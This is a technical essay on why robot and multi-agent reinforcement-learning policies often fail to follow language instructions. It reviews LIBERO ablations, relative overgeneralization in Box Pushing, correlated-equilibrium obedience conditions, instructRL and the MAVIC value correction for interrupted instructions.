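The bound limits how much a model can gain from using the instruction but doesn't prove that the model will ignore it. Xu and colleagues add that a policy based on vision alone is simpler, so training will tend to find it. This claim about how networks learn needs experimental support.

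### Removing the instruction

The simplest experiment is to remove the instruction and measure how much the robot's performance drops. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a standard model on 24 simulated tabletop tasks without any instructions. It succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same model with instructions.

They repeated this on LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark with four sets of ten tasks. In three of the sets, each scene has one task, but in the fourth, LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction distinguishes putting a bowl on the stove from putting it in a drawer.

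In a different version of the test, Fang, Feng and colleagues (*When Vision Overrides Language*, 2026) took three models trained with instructions (OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5) and left the instruction blank during testing. The table gives the models' success rates without the instruction, followed by the rates with it in brackets.

| Model | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
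| Lian and colleagues' model, trained without instructions | 90.2% (97.8%) | 99.6% (98.8%) | 86.0% (92.0%) | 9.8% (97.4%) |
| OpenVLA-OFT, instruction blank | 83.2% (97.6%) | 98.2% (98.4%) | 85.0% (94.5%) | 10.0% (97.9%) |
| π0.5, instruction blank | 68.2% (98.8%) | 56.6% (98.2%) | 71.6% (92.4%) | 10.2% (98.0%) |
| π0, instruction blank | 28.0% (96.8%) | 26.8% (98.8%) | 15.6% (85.2%) | 3.4% (95.8%) |

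A robot that picked one of ten possible goals at random would succeed about 10% of the time. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, with a much smaller model that they retrained without language. Its success on LIBERO-Goal dropped from 95.8% to 9.2%, while its success on the other three sets dropped by at most 11.2 percentage points. On RoboTwin, a set of 50 tasks for two-armed robots in which the scene shows which task to do, removing language raised success by about 2.7 points.

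These results agree well with the bound. Language made a large difference where one scene had several goals and little or none where the scene determined the task. The results also show that a high score on most of LIBERO is poor evidence that a robot follows instructions.

But a model that can manage without instructions may still use them when it has them. In their third experiment, Lian and colleagues trained models on two large collections of real recordings. The model without instructions reached a loss of 0.13, against 0.08 for the model with them, and they call these values comparable. In a simulator with unfamiliar scenes, however, the model without instructions almost never succeeded, while the model with them succeeded 55% of the time. The second model was presumably getting something useful from the instructions.

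Blank instructions have a different weakness, because a model that has always received a sentence may malfunction without one. So it is hard to tell from the table whether π0 depended on the meaning of the instruction or malfunctioned because it had none.

### Changing the instruction

A better test is to keep the scene and change the instruction. Fang and colleagues wrote 50 feasible new tasks for LIBERO scenes, such as picking up an object that had only been part of the background. They recorded how often each robot did the new task and how often it did the one it had learned in that scene.

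| Model | Completed the instructed task | Completed the old task instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The difficulty of carrying out the new tasks was not the main reason the robots failed. In one group of tasks, Fang and colleagues removed the object that the robot had learned to pick up and changed nothing else, and average success across the three models rose from 20% to 40%. The familiar object had been attracting the robots much as the big box does, although it had never earned them a reward.

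The same thing happened on a real robot arm. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 to pick up one of three identical cups, all of which require the same grasping skill. They used 20 demonstrations for the middle cup and one each for the left and right cups. The robot touched the correct cup in 20% of trials when asked for the left one and in 30% when asked for the right one.

Chen and colleagues also changed the instruction while keeping the image fixed, but they measured the effect inside the model. Their design uses the instruction to help select 48 pieces of visual information from each camera image. Changing the instruction altered this visual summary by 49.7%. When they passed on all 256 pieces instead, the change was only 5.4%, and success on LIBERO-Goal fell from 95.8% to 55.8%. Both versions were trained on the same ambiguous data, so a model's design also affects how well it uses an instruction.

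### Making the instruction count for more

Lian and colleagues change the training objective so that it favours listening. Their method, LangForce, compares two predictions from one network, one based on the scene alone and one that also uses the instruction, and aims to increase

log π(a | s, l) − log p(a | s) = log p(l | a, s) − log p(l | s).

An action scores well if someone who saw it could guess the instruction better than they could from the scene alone. Scoring actions this way raised success from 55.2% to 66.5% in unfamiliar simulated scenes, and from 59% to 81% on a real arm that had to pick up one of four vegetables.

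Xu and colleagues instead split training into two stages. They first train the model on images alone to learn which actions are possible in a scene, then freeze that part and train additional layers that take in the instruction. Since the model has already learned what it can from the images, it can improve further mainly by using the instruction. But the bound still applies in the second stage. If the instruction almost never matters in the recordings, the new layers have almost nothing to learn.

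Fang and colleagues leave the trained model alone and adjust its output. At each moment they calculate one movement with the instruction and one without it, and then exaggerate the difference:

a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without).

With ω = 1.5, the instruction has one and a half times its usual effect. In the best version, which uses a separate model to supply the movement without the instruction, π0.5's success rate on the 50 new tasks rose from 13.2% to 21.7%. OpenVLA-OFT improved only from 0.4% to 2.1%, even with ω = 3, presumably because the instruction barely affects its output, so there is little effect to amplify.

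They also tried to get both movements from a single model by deleting the instruction from random training examples. This model did much worse than the unmodified one. In one group of tasks, success fell from 24.4% to 3.7%.

### When the instruction overrides the camera

A model that responds more strongly to language can fail in a different way. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested several models on altered versions of LIBERO. Some versions asked for a different object in the same scene, while others moved the objects but kept the instruction. Averaged over three of the task sets, LangForce succeeded 23% of the time when the instruction changed, compared with less than 1% for π0.5. When the objects moved, LangForce succeeded 8% of the time and π0.5 25%. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective. Still, Xu and colleagues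 suggest that LangForce may rely too much on language and too little on what the camera shows.

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (November 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues studied this second failure in six models, recording where the gripper first closed. In the first test, they asked for a different object in a familiar scene. That object was not where it had been in its own demonstrations, so the robot might go to any of three places.

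| Model | Place of the scene's usual task | Place where the named object used to be | The named object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 167 of 200 | 30 | 0 |
| π0 | 0 of 200 | 197 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 3 of 200 | 191 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 36 of 200 | 157 | 2 |

The first three models ignored the instruction entirely or almost entirely. The other three responded strongly to it, but they associated the object's name with a location and reached for whatever was there. π0 would score very well on a test of mutual information. It would also have appeared to follow instructions in ordinary LIBERO scenes, where the named object is always in its usual place.

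This complicates Fang and colleagues' results a little. Each task in LIBERO's Object set puts its target in one of two fixed positions, so the position a robot remembers for a new object can be the same as the old task's target position. Some robots that seemed to be following the scene may have been following the instruction but going to the wrong place.

In the second test, Zhang and colleagues swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same. Five of the models closed the gripper at the requested object's old location in 796 of 800 trials and never on the object. π0.5 went to the old location in 121 of 200 trials and reached the object in 42.

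They then looked for the cause inside π0.5, where an instruction can affect movement by two routes. The parts of the network that process the image receive the instruction, which lets them locate the named object, and the parts that generate movements also receive it directly. By a stricter count that left out cases where the moved object stood in a place familiar from another task, the intact model found the object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route increased it to 64. So the model could often locate the object, but the direct route made the arm return to the remembered place.

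Blocking the direct route made almost no difference in the original scenes, where the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials. Both routes lead to the same place when the object hasn't moved, so training on such scenes doesn't favor the route that uses the camera.

This also shows a weakness in exaggerating the effect of the whole instruction, which strengthens both routes. When Zhang and colleagues tested Fang and colleagues' method with the objects moved, the robot reached a can of soup in 5 of 50 trials, down from 21, and mostly grabbed the butter that now stood in the soup's old place. Success on the original LIBERO tasks also fell, from 96.7% to 87.7%, although Fang and colleagues had found no such loss on their real robot.

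Strengthening the route through the image while suppressing the direct route worked better. Task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8% on the Object set with moved objects, and fell only to 95.2% on the original tasks.

### Same situation, different instruction

For an instruction to affect what a learner does, training has to include situations that look alike but come with different instructions and require different actions. Asking for the same cup in ten different ways increases H(l | s) but not I(a; l | s), because the right action is the same each time. Adding more tasks does not help either if each has its own scene, because the learner can tell from the scene which task to do.

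A few suitable examples may help considerably. Fang and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations for four less familiar tasks on their real robot, while keeping 20 for the main task in each scene. π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of these four tasks, 8 with one of each, and 22 with two of each. The numbers are small, but they support Lian and colleagues' recommendation to collect recordings in ambiguous scenes. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that robots also need recordings of the same instruction with the object in different places, so that they cannot learn the object's name as a label for a location.

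For reward-trained agents, the reward must also make the different action worthwhile. Box Pushing already meets the rest of the condition, because the grid looks the same with or without an instruction, so the robots cannot infer the instruction from the scene as the demonstration-trained robots did. If the reward for obeying is large enough and they still push the big box, the cause must be how they learn from that reward. A demonstration shows a robot the right action for each instruction, but a team trained on reward has to discover it, and both robots may have to change what they do before either benefits.

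## Why teammates have to change course together

The break-even bonus of 280 points comes from treating the team as one decision-maker. But each robot chooses its own actions, and Lin and colleagues point out that both robots must give up the +300 to obey the instruction to push the small boxes. The team can therefore gain by obeying an instruction even when neither robot would gain by obeying it alone.

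Suppose the designer gives a bonus of 400 points only if both robots go to small boxes. The team then earns 420 points if both obey the instruction and 300 if both ignore it. If only one obeys, the team gets 20 points for the small box and loses 10 because the other robot pushes the big box alone.

| | Partner goes to a small box | Partner goes to the big box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot goes to a small box | 420 | 10 |
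| Robot goes to the big box | 10 | 300 |

Let x be the probability that the partner goes to a small box. The robot does better by going to one too only if

420x + 10(1 − x) > 10x + 300(1 − x),

which means x > 290/700, or about 41%.

Robots that have learned to push the big box rarely switch to the small boxes at the same time. If each goes to a small box in 5% of instructed episodes, independently of the other, both do so in only one instructed episode in 400. At that rate, a robot averages about 31 points when it tries a small box and about 286 when it stays with the big one. Training therefore makes each robot less likely to try a small box, even though the team would gain 120 points if both switched.

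Changing gradually doesn't help either. If both robots obey with probability x, the team's average reward is

700x² − 580x + 300.

The reward falls from 300 points when teammates never obey to about 180 when they obey 41% of the time, and returns to 300 only when they obey 83% of the time. A learner that moves in small steps towards higher reward will not cross this dip.

A larger joint bonus lowers the threshold, but slowly. With 1,000 points it is 22%, and the bonus has to reach 5,500 points to bring it down to 5%. It is more effective to change which outcomes the designer rewards. For a single decision-maker, only the sum of the bonus b and the penalty p mattered. For two robots, a penalty on delivering the big box works better than a bonus for joint obedience, because it lowers the reward for what they already do. The threshold becomes

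x > (290 − p) / (300 + b − p).

| Joint bonus b | Penalty p for delivering the big box | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 0 | 41% |
| 200 | 200 | 30% |
| 110 | 290 | 0% |

In the last row, a robot whose partner is at the big box earns 10 points whichever box it chooses, so a small box is the better choice if there is any chance that the partner goes to one too. Replacing the base reward during an instruction has the same effect, because two robots that ignore the instruction then earn nothing. The designer could also reward each robot that obeys. At 200 points per robot, the threshold is 30%, and above 290 points there is no threshold.

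### Relative overgeneralization

Agents that learn separately tend to avoid an action that is best only when their partner matches it. Researchers call this tendency relative overgeneralization, a term from earlier work on evolutionary algorithms. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with two agents who each choose A, B or C and share the reward:

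| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +3 | −6 | −6 |
| B | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −6 | 0 | 0 |

If the partner chooses A with probability x, choosing A earns 3x − 6(1 − x) on average, and choosing B or C earns −6x. A is better only if x > 2/5. Agents that begin by choosing at random pick A a third of the time, so A averages −3 points and the other actions average −2. Both agents therefore learn to choose A less often, which lowers the average reward their partner gets from A.

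The threshold in Box Pushing is almost the same, at 41%, but the starting point depends on what the robots have learned in other episodes. Robots that chose randomly between the two kinds of box would start above the threshold and might learn to obey. But most episodes have no instruction and reward the big box, so the robots learn to go there. Until they respond to the instruction, they do the same in the instructed episodes, and each robot's partner is nearly always at the big box.

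Larger teams make the problem worse. *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2019) uses a game in which six agents earn 6 points if they all choose the first of three actions, nothing if only some do, and 3 points if none do. When everyone chooses at random, an agent averages about 0.025 points when it picks the first action and about 0.4 when it picks either of the others.

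Several kinds of network were trained on 100,000 random joint choices, so the agents did not need to discover the good outcome. Networks that valued each agent's action separately still failed to rank the coordinated choice correctly. A single network with an output for each of the 729 joint choices could not learn them all in that time. Only the method that added up learned values for every pair of agents ranked the coordinated choice correctly. Adding up values for every group of three gave that choice a large negative value.

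Some remedies make agents optimistic about their partners. Zhu and colleagues describe learners that update a value estimate only when the result is better than expected, use a smaller learning rate for disappointing results, or ignore some of those results. Their own method estimates which situations could follow an action, depending on what the partner does, and learns from the most valuable one. It often matched or outperformed the earlier methods.

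An optimistic robot in Box Pushing would give a lot of weight to the one joint attempt that earned 420 points and little to the many that earned 10. This would help if the partner's unreliability were the only reason for the low rewards. But a robot that cannot yet tell instructed episodes from the rest might also expect 420 points when there is no instruction, and go to the small boxes every time. Zhu and colleagues developed their method for deterministic environments, but when instructions arrive at random, the reward looks random to a robot that has not learned to use them.

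### When the big box is the risky choice

The same tendency can also pull robots away from the large reward, as it did when the robots that Xiao and colleagues trained separately settled on the small boxes to avoid the penalty for pushing the big box alone. If two robots at the small boxes deliver both at once for 40 points, going to the big box is better when

300x + 10(1 − x) > 10x + 40(1 − x),

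where x is now the probability that the partner joins in at the big box. The threshold is only about 9%. In *ToMacVF* (2025), which keeps the 10-point penalty but scores the big box at 100 and a small box at 10, it is about 17%.

These thresholds are harder to reach than they look, because a robot at the big box needs its partner to push at the same moment. Xiao and colleagues found that robots that sample their actions independently rarely manage this.

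Xiao and colleagues improved the robots' performance by giving each robot's critic the positions of both robots and all the boxes during training, while the robots still acted on what they could see. Such a critic can distinguish a penalty that its robot caused from one that the partner caused. With these critics, the robots did nearly as well as a single controller. When both robots shared one critic, which updated whenever either robot finished a macro-action, performance dropped as the grid grew.

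Storing past experience helped too, because robots could learn repeatedly from a rare successful push. *Macro-Action-Based Multi-Agent/Robot Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2022) reports near-optimal results for robots that each learned separately, on grids as large as 30 by 30. These robots reused stored experience and gave disappointing results less weight. The penalty for pushing alone was also only 5 points, so it is hard to say how much each difference contributed.

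Relative overgeneralization therefore favours whichever choice is safer given what the partner usually does. Early in training, that may be pushing a small box. Once both robots reliably push the big box, pushing it becomes the safer choice, and a later instruction to leave it requires them to give up the coordination that made them successful.

A designer could check how much this contributes to low compliance by training a single controller for both robots on the same rewards. If the controller follows the instruction and separately controlled robots do not, the team's incentive is large enough and the robots are failing to coordinate.

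### When obedience sustains itself

Game theory has a condition for when separate agents will follow a shared recommendation. It comes from correlated equilibrium, an idea that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974 and that Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, review. A mediator draws a joint plan from a known probability distribution p and privately tells each agent its own part. The plan is an equilibrium if no agent, having heard its part, gains by deviating alone:

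Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

In this formula, called the obedience condition, aᵢ is the action recommended to agent i, bᵢ is any alternative, a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions, and uᵢ is agent i's payoff. Both sums run over all possible values of a₋ᵢ.

The condition also covers agents who coordinate without a mediator, using any shared or private signals, such as traffic lights or the weather. A mediator whose recommendations meet the condition can produce any outcome that these agents can achieve in equilibrium. Forges and Ray describe this as a special case of Roger Myerson's revelation principle.

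One of Aumann's examples shows what a mediator can add. Each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 3, 0 |
| Bottom | 7, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

The mediator picks top-left, top-right or bottom-left with equal probability. A row player who hears "top" knows that the column player is equally likely to have heard "left" or "right". Obeying earns 4 points on average, compared with 3.5 for playing bottom and 1.5 for playing middle. A row player who hears "bottom" knows that the column player heard "left", so obeying earns 7, the largest possible payoff. The same reasoning applies to the column player. Each player averages 5 points, compared with about 4.7 in the best equilibrium without a mediator.

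An instruction to a robot team is simpler because both robots receive the same plan. If one robot goes to a small box, its partner earns at least 20 points by doing the same but only 10 by pushing the big box alone, so the small box is the better choice even without a bonus. Robots that choose separately could therefore keep obeying an instruction that a jointly optimised team would reject in favour of the 300 points for pushing the big box together.

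Pushing the big box together also meets the condition, since a robot that leaves for a small box cuts the team's reward from 300 to 10. The condition identifies plans that are stable once everyone follows them, but it does not cover how agents get from one plan to another. Without a bonus, a robot should go to a small box only if its partner does so with a probability above 290/300, or about 97%. If the partner returned to the big box one time in twenty, the robot should return too. With the joint bonus of 400, the robot should still obey even if its partner disobeyed half the time.

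A robot also has a weaker incentive to do nothing. The team earns 20 points even if the robot stands still while its partner delivers a small box, so without a bonus the robot may leave the work to its partner.

People seem to follow recommendations readily. Forges and Ray report that the vast majority of participants in laboratory experiments did what a mediator recommended, although the reason is hard to establish. Learning agents don't have this habit unless they acquire it in training.

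### Choosing between equally good plans

One way to move both agents towards the same plan is to use a language model's interpretation of the instruction during training. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, call their version instructRL. A language model receives the instruction and a short description of what the agent has just observed, and assigns a probability to each action. The agent then chooses the action with the highest value of

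Q(τ, a) + λ log p_LLM(a).

Q(τ, a) is the learned value of action a after history τ, and λ sets the weight given to the language model. The agent also uses this sum to predict its next action when it updates Q, but Q includes only the game's rewards.

The first test was a game called Say-Select. Each of five balls is worth +1 or −1, and Alice can see the values but Bob can't. Alice says a number, and Bob picks up a ball or quits. Each ball Bob picks up goes back on the table with a value of −1. Many arbitrary codes earn the maximum score, and ordinary learning arrived at different ones in different runs, so a person who joined the game would struggle to guess the code.

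Hu and Sadigh gave Bob the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner" and set λ to 0.25. In all ten runs, Bob learned to pick up the ball that Alice named and to quit when she repeated a number. Following the instruction literally would mean picking up the same ball again, but by then it is worth −1. Bob learned to quit because of the reward, which the instruction was too weak to override.

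The second test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and they have a limited number of hints. Experienced players often agree that a hint about colour means "play this card" and a hint about rank means "save it", though the reverse works equally well. Agents trained with an instruction to use one of these conventions adopted it. They scored 23.8 and 23.9 when playing with copies of themselves, compared with 24.0 for agents trained without an instruction.

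Ten people then played one game with each of three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Average score | Games lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained without an instruction | 9.8 | 5 of 10 |
| Trained with an instruction that the person did not know | 7.8 | 6 of 10 |
| Trained with an instruction that the person knew | 18.7 | 1 of 10 |

A lost game scores zero, which explains much of the gap. The agents in the last two rows had the same training, so the difference between those rows came from what the people knew. Even with so few players, this is good evidence that a shared plan matters when each plan works only if both partners follow it.

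Agents need the instruction during training. When Hu and Sadigh added the language model's preferences to an agent that had already been trained, it played worse with copies of itself. With partners trained on the instruction, its score rose by less than 0.2 points at best. The value of a hint depends on how the partner will interpret it, and the agent had learned the value of its hints under a different convention.

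### The weight needed to give up 280 points

InstructRL works in these games because the plans are nearly tied. An instructed action overtakes a more valuable one only if

λ × (difference in log probability) > difference in Q.

In Hanabi, Hu and Sadigh asked the language model whether the agent should take each action, scored "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and converted the scores into probabilities. The log probability of a "yes" action is therefore exactly 1 higher than that of a "no" action. λ started at 0.15, so a "yes" initially gave an action a 0.15-point advantage over one with a "no". They halved λ repeatedly during training.

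To make a single controller in Box Pushing give up the big box without a bonus, λ would have to exceed 280, nearly 1,900 times the starting value in Hanabi. The games' different scales explain only part of this gap. If the big box were worth 25 points, like a perfect game of Hanabi, λ would still have to be about 155 times Hanabi's starting value. Using the language model's own probabilities would lower the required λ. If the model gave the small box 99% and the big box 1%, a λ of about 61 would be enough on the original scale.

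With such a large weight, the rewards would also no longer protect against the language model's mistakes. With a simpler instruction in Hanabi, the language model got about 3% of the questions wrong, yet the agents learned almost the same strategy because the game's rewards corrected them. With λ above 280, a wrong answer about when to push could outweigh the 10-point penalty every time.

Separate robots might not need the weight λ permanently. While its partner is at the big box, a robot that moves to a small box lowers the reward by 290 points, so λ has to be above 290 to move it. But the same language model would advise both robots, so they could move together. Each robot would then do better by staying at the small boxes than by returning to the big box alone, and the designer could reduce λ as Hu and Sadigh did. Separate robots could stay at the small boxes even after λ fell below 280,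 whereas a single controller would return to the big box. Hu and Sadigh did not test a conflict like this, and even a little random exploration could push a partner's reliability below the 97% that the robots would need to stay at the small boxes.

### Giving the whole team consistent instructions

*ICCO* (Yano, Shibata and colleagues, 2025) adds a coordinator that sees the whole situation and sends each robot its own version of the instruction. Three robots must collect resources and stop an invader from reaching their base, but each can see only 0.65 metres around it. A person gives an instruction such as "Go right", and a language model turns it into a series of positions for each robot. The coordinator combines these positions with the state of the task and sends each robot a list of numbers. The robot acts on this list and on what it can see.

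They trained the coordinator and the robots together on the sum of a task reward and a reward for following the instruction. They also added a term that increases the mutual information between the messages and the robots' later behaviour, so that the robots learn to respond to the messages. Without this term, the robots neither collected resources nor defended the base effectively.

The robots themselves learned with QMIX, which combines a separate value for each robot into a value for the team. Raising one robot's value can never lower the team's. Zhu and colleagues note that this constraint makes QMIX prone to relative overgeneralization, because it cannot represent how the value of one agent's action depends on what the others do. A coordinator can get around this limitation because each robot's values then depend on a message that takes the other robots into account.

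Yano and colleagues compared ICCO with a version of QMIX in which every robot saw the whole situation and received the instruction directly. When the instruction was to gather at the centre, which suited the task, ICCO's robots gathered more closely, collected more resources and stopped more invaders than the QMIX robots. When the instruction conflicted with the task, the QMIX robots followed it but largely failed at the task. ICCO's robots collected fewer resources than at the centre but still stopped invaders, and they earned a higher total reward than the QMIX robots.

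This conflict was much milder than the one in Box Pushing. A robot earned 5 points for picking up a resource and about 1.3 for each step in exactly the instructed direction, so four such steps were worth more than a pickup. No single reward was large enough to determine the best plan.

In Box Pushing, a coordinator could send both robots to the small boxes or both to the big one. This would remove the two outcomes worth 10 points, so only the team's break-even bonus of 280 would matter. A coordinator trained on the total reward should obey the person if the joint bonus is 400, but if it is 200, it would send both robots to the big box whatever the person asked for.

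## How interrupting instructions distort value estimates

A team with a single controller and a large enough reward for obeying can still learn the wrong behaviour if instructions interrupt its work. The next update combines a reward earned under one objective with a value estimate made under another, a problem Lin and colleagues call cross-contamination.

Let V(h, c) be the value estimate for history h while instruction c is active, and V(h, none) the estimate while the team works on the base task. Suppose a robot acts with no instruction active, and an instruction c arrives before its next choice with probability β. On average, ordinary training moves V(h, none) towards

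r + γ [ β V(h′, c) + (1 − β) V(h′, none) ].

Here r is the base reward for the action, h′ is the history after it, and γ is the discount factor. The term with 1 − β is the value of continuing the base task. The term with β is the value of the same position once the instruction has arrived, including any bonuses and penalties attached to the instruction. Those bonuses and penalties therefore affect the value estimates for situations where nobody has given an instruction.

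If instructions do arrive with probability β, the formula correctly predicts the total reward that the robot will collect. But the designer wants robots that do the base task as well as if nobody ever interrupted them, and that obey when somebody does.

Mixing does not always change behaviour. If an instruction reduces a robot's reward by 50 points wherever the robot is, all its options lose the same amount and their ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when the loss depends on where the robot is when the instruction arrives.

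### Avoiding a cutting board that nobody has forbidden

In Lin and colleagues' kitchen, agents earn 10 points for chopping a vegetable and lose 50 for an action that breaks a ban. Suppose an agent sets out for the left cutting board, and there is a 30% chance that someone bans the board while the agent is on its way. The agent has not yet learned to stop, so it carries on and loses 50 points. Without discounting, the learned value of setting out for the board is

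0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8.

Doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent learns to avoid the board even when nothing forbids it. With these rewards, this happens whenever β is above 1/6.

Setting out for the board would be worth 7 points if the agent always stopped when the ban arrived, and worth more than zero as long as it stopped in over 53% of cases. But an agent that has begun to avoid the board is rarely heading there when a ban arrives, so it gets little practice at stopping.

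The actual kitchen task also has a 200-point reward for the finished dish, which should outweigh a few penalties, but the agents have to discover the recipe themselves and can collect many penalties before they finish their first dish. Some of Lin and colleagues' instructions ban the left cutting board and others the right, so the penalties discourage agents from using either. Agents that avoid both boards can't break a ban on either one, which would explain how the ordinarily trained agents complied with 93% of instructions while scoring almost nothing on the base task.

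### Why interrupted macro-actions make it worse

An instruction is more likely to arrive during a longer action. If the chance is 5% at each step, it is 30% over a seven-step walk and 64% over a 20-step walk. The β of 0.3 in the kitchen example could therefore come from fairly rare instructions during an ordinary walk across the room.

An interruption also removes the reward the robot was working towards. In the earlier example of bootstrapping, a robot walked for four steps to the big box, and its estimate for the starting position rose from 100 to 114. Now suppose an instruction to go to the small boxes arrives after two steps, and the critic's estimate for the robot's position under that instruction is 20. The robot has received no reward so far, so the target is just the discounted estimate, 0.99² × 20, or about 20. The estimate for the starting position falls from 100 to 92.

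The actor learns from the same comparison. The walk turned out about 80 points worse than the critic had predicted. Training therefore makes the robot less likely to walk to the big box when there is no instruction, even though nothing was wrong with that choice when the robot made it.

Because longer actions are interrupted more often, the rewards attached to instructions also affect the choice between long and short actions. Penalties encourage agents to stay put, while bonuses encourage them to be in the right place before anyone asks. Lin and colleagues observed the second effect when they attached a bonus to requests for the tomato. Their ordinarily trained agents concentrated on it when they should have divided the ingredients between them.

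Interruptions usually help the agent in research on macro-actions. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, describes agents that drop a macro-action when a better one becomes available. If the macro-actions are fixed, an agent that interrupts them by a suitable rule does at least as well as one that always finishes them. This guarantee does not apply to interruptions by a person, because a person's instruction arrives for reasons unrelated to the agent's value estimates.

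Giving each objective its own network does not solve the problem. Lin and colleagues tried using one actor and critic for the base task and another pair for instructions, but while instructions were active, the agents still earned less than they did with the full correction. They attribute the shortfall to changes of instruction, when the target for one critic includes an estimate from the other.

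### How the big box can swamp an instruction

Contamination also runs in the other direction when an instruction ends. If it ends before the robot's next choice with probability δ, ordinary training moves the estimate under the instruction towards

r_c + γ [ δ V(h′, none) + (1 − δ) V(h′, c) ],

where r_c is the reward while instruction c is active. The base task's large reward now enters the estimates for situations in which the robots should be obeying.

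When the designer replaces the base reward during an instruction, robots learn to wait beside the big box because the instruction may end before their next choice. If there is a 30% chance of that, waiting is worth at least 0.3 × 300, or 90 points, more than the 50 points for delivering a small box.

If the big box were worth 100, as in the 2020 scoring, one round of waiting would be worth only 30, less than the small box. A dominant reward can therefore distort the value estimates even after the designer has removed it from the instruction's own reward.

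### The correction, step by step

Lin and colleagues' remedy is called Macro-Action Value Correction for Instruction Compliance, or MAVIC. It changes the update only when the instruction changes:

1. When a macro-action finishes or an instruction interrupts it, compare the instruction now active, c′, with the one that was active when the robot chose the macro-action, c. If they are the same, make the ordinary update.
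2. If they differ, subtract the discounted value of the new situation under the new instruction, γ^τ V(h′, c′).
3. Add the discounted value of the same situation under the old instruction, γ^τ V(h′, c).
4. Use the result to update the critic and the actor.

As before, τ is the number of steps that the macro-action lasted, and r is the discounted reward it collected in that time. The corrected reward is

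R′ = r − γ^τ V(h′, c′) + γ^τ V(h′, c).

The ordinary update then adds the value of the next situation under the instruction now active, γ^τ V(h′, c′). This cancels the subtracted term and leaves

R′ + γ^τ V(h′, c′) = r + γ^τ V(h′, c).

So the robot updates its estimate as if the old instruction still applied. In the kitchen example, suppose the critic correctly values the agent's position on the way to the board at 10 without a ban and −50 with one. If the ban arrives, the corrected reward is 0 + 50 + 10 = 60, and adding −50 gives a target of 10, the value without a ban.

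| | Ordinary target | MAVIC target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No ban arrives (70%) | 10 | 10 |
| A ban arrives (30%) | −50 | 10 |
| Average | −8 | 10 |

The penalty still lowers the value of using the board during a ban, because the agent makes its next choice with the ban in force and loses 50 points if it continues to the board. The agent can therefore learn to stop without learning to stay away from the board at other times.

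With the correction, the target in Box Pushing is computed as if the instruction were permanent, so the value of standing beside the big box no longer includes 30% of 300 points. Waiting is then worth nothing, and delivering a small box for 50 points is the better choice.

A programmer could skip the subtraction and addition and write the final target directly, but expressing the correction as a reward lets Lin and colleagues reuse existing results about learning with macro-actions, which hold for rewards in general. A formula in their appendix for the value of an interrupted macro-action includes the subtracted and added terms but omits the bootstrapped value that should cancel the subtracted term. Taken literally, the formula would give 60 points for setting out for the cutting board, not 10.

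The cancellation is exact only if the target looks one macro-action ahead. For the kitchen and the warehouse, Lin and colleagues list five-step targets, which add up the rewards from several choices before they bootstrap. Suppose the instruction changes after the first of these choices. Unless the programmer ends the sum there, the target with one-step actions is

r + γ V(h′, c) + γ [ G′ − V(h′, c′) ],

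where G′ is the return that follows under the new instruction. The quantity in brackets averages zero if the critic has estimated V(h′, c′) correctly. Early in training, it might still value the agent's position during a ban at 0. If the agent then uses the board and loses 50 points, the target is 10 − 50 = −40, and most of the contamination is back.

### What the lemma and theorem guarantee

Lin and colleagues prove a lemma that compares two tasks under any fixed policy. In the first, instructions come and go, and the reward is the corrected one. In the second, one instruction is permanently active. In any situation with that instruction active, the policy has the same value in both tasks, so its value there doesn't depend on the other instructions' rewards or on the probability that one of them arrives.

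By the theorem, a policy that is optimal under the corrected reward is also optimal for each instruction separately, including the base task. The proof is by contradiction. If some other policy did better under one instruction, then by the lemma it would also have a higher value under the corrected reward, so the first policy could not have been optimal.

These results use the policy's true values, but training has only the critic's estimates. In the kitchen example, if the critic values the interrupted agent's position at v without a ban, the learned value of setting out for the board is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3v. An estimate of 4 lowers this from 10 to 8.2, which does little harm. The agent would avoid the board only if the estimate were below about −23.

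Value estimates are accurate only if the team has experienced each instruction in enough situations. This is harder with interrupted macro-actions, because MAVIC needs the value under the old instruction of a position halfway through a walk. Robots rarely choose an action at such a position unless an instruction has just arrived or ended, so the critic has to estimate many of these values from other positions.

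Training on interrupted episodes improves coverage. Lin and colleagues point out that a robot that hears "don't move" from the start of an episode, and learns to obey, experiences that instruction only at its starting position. If the instruction arrives at random times, the robot experiences it in many places.

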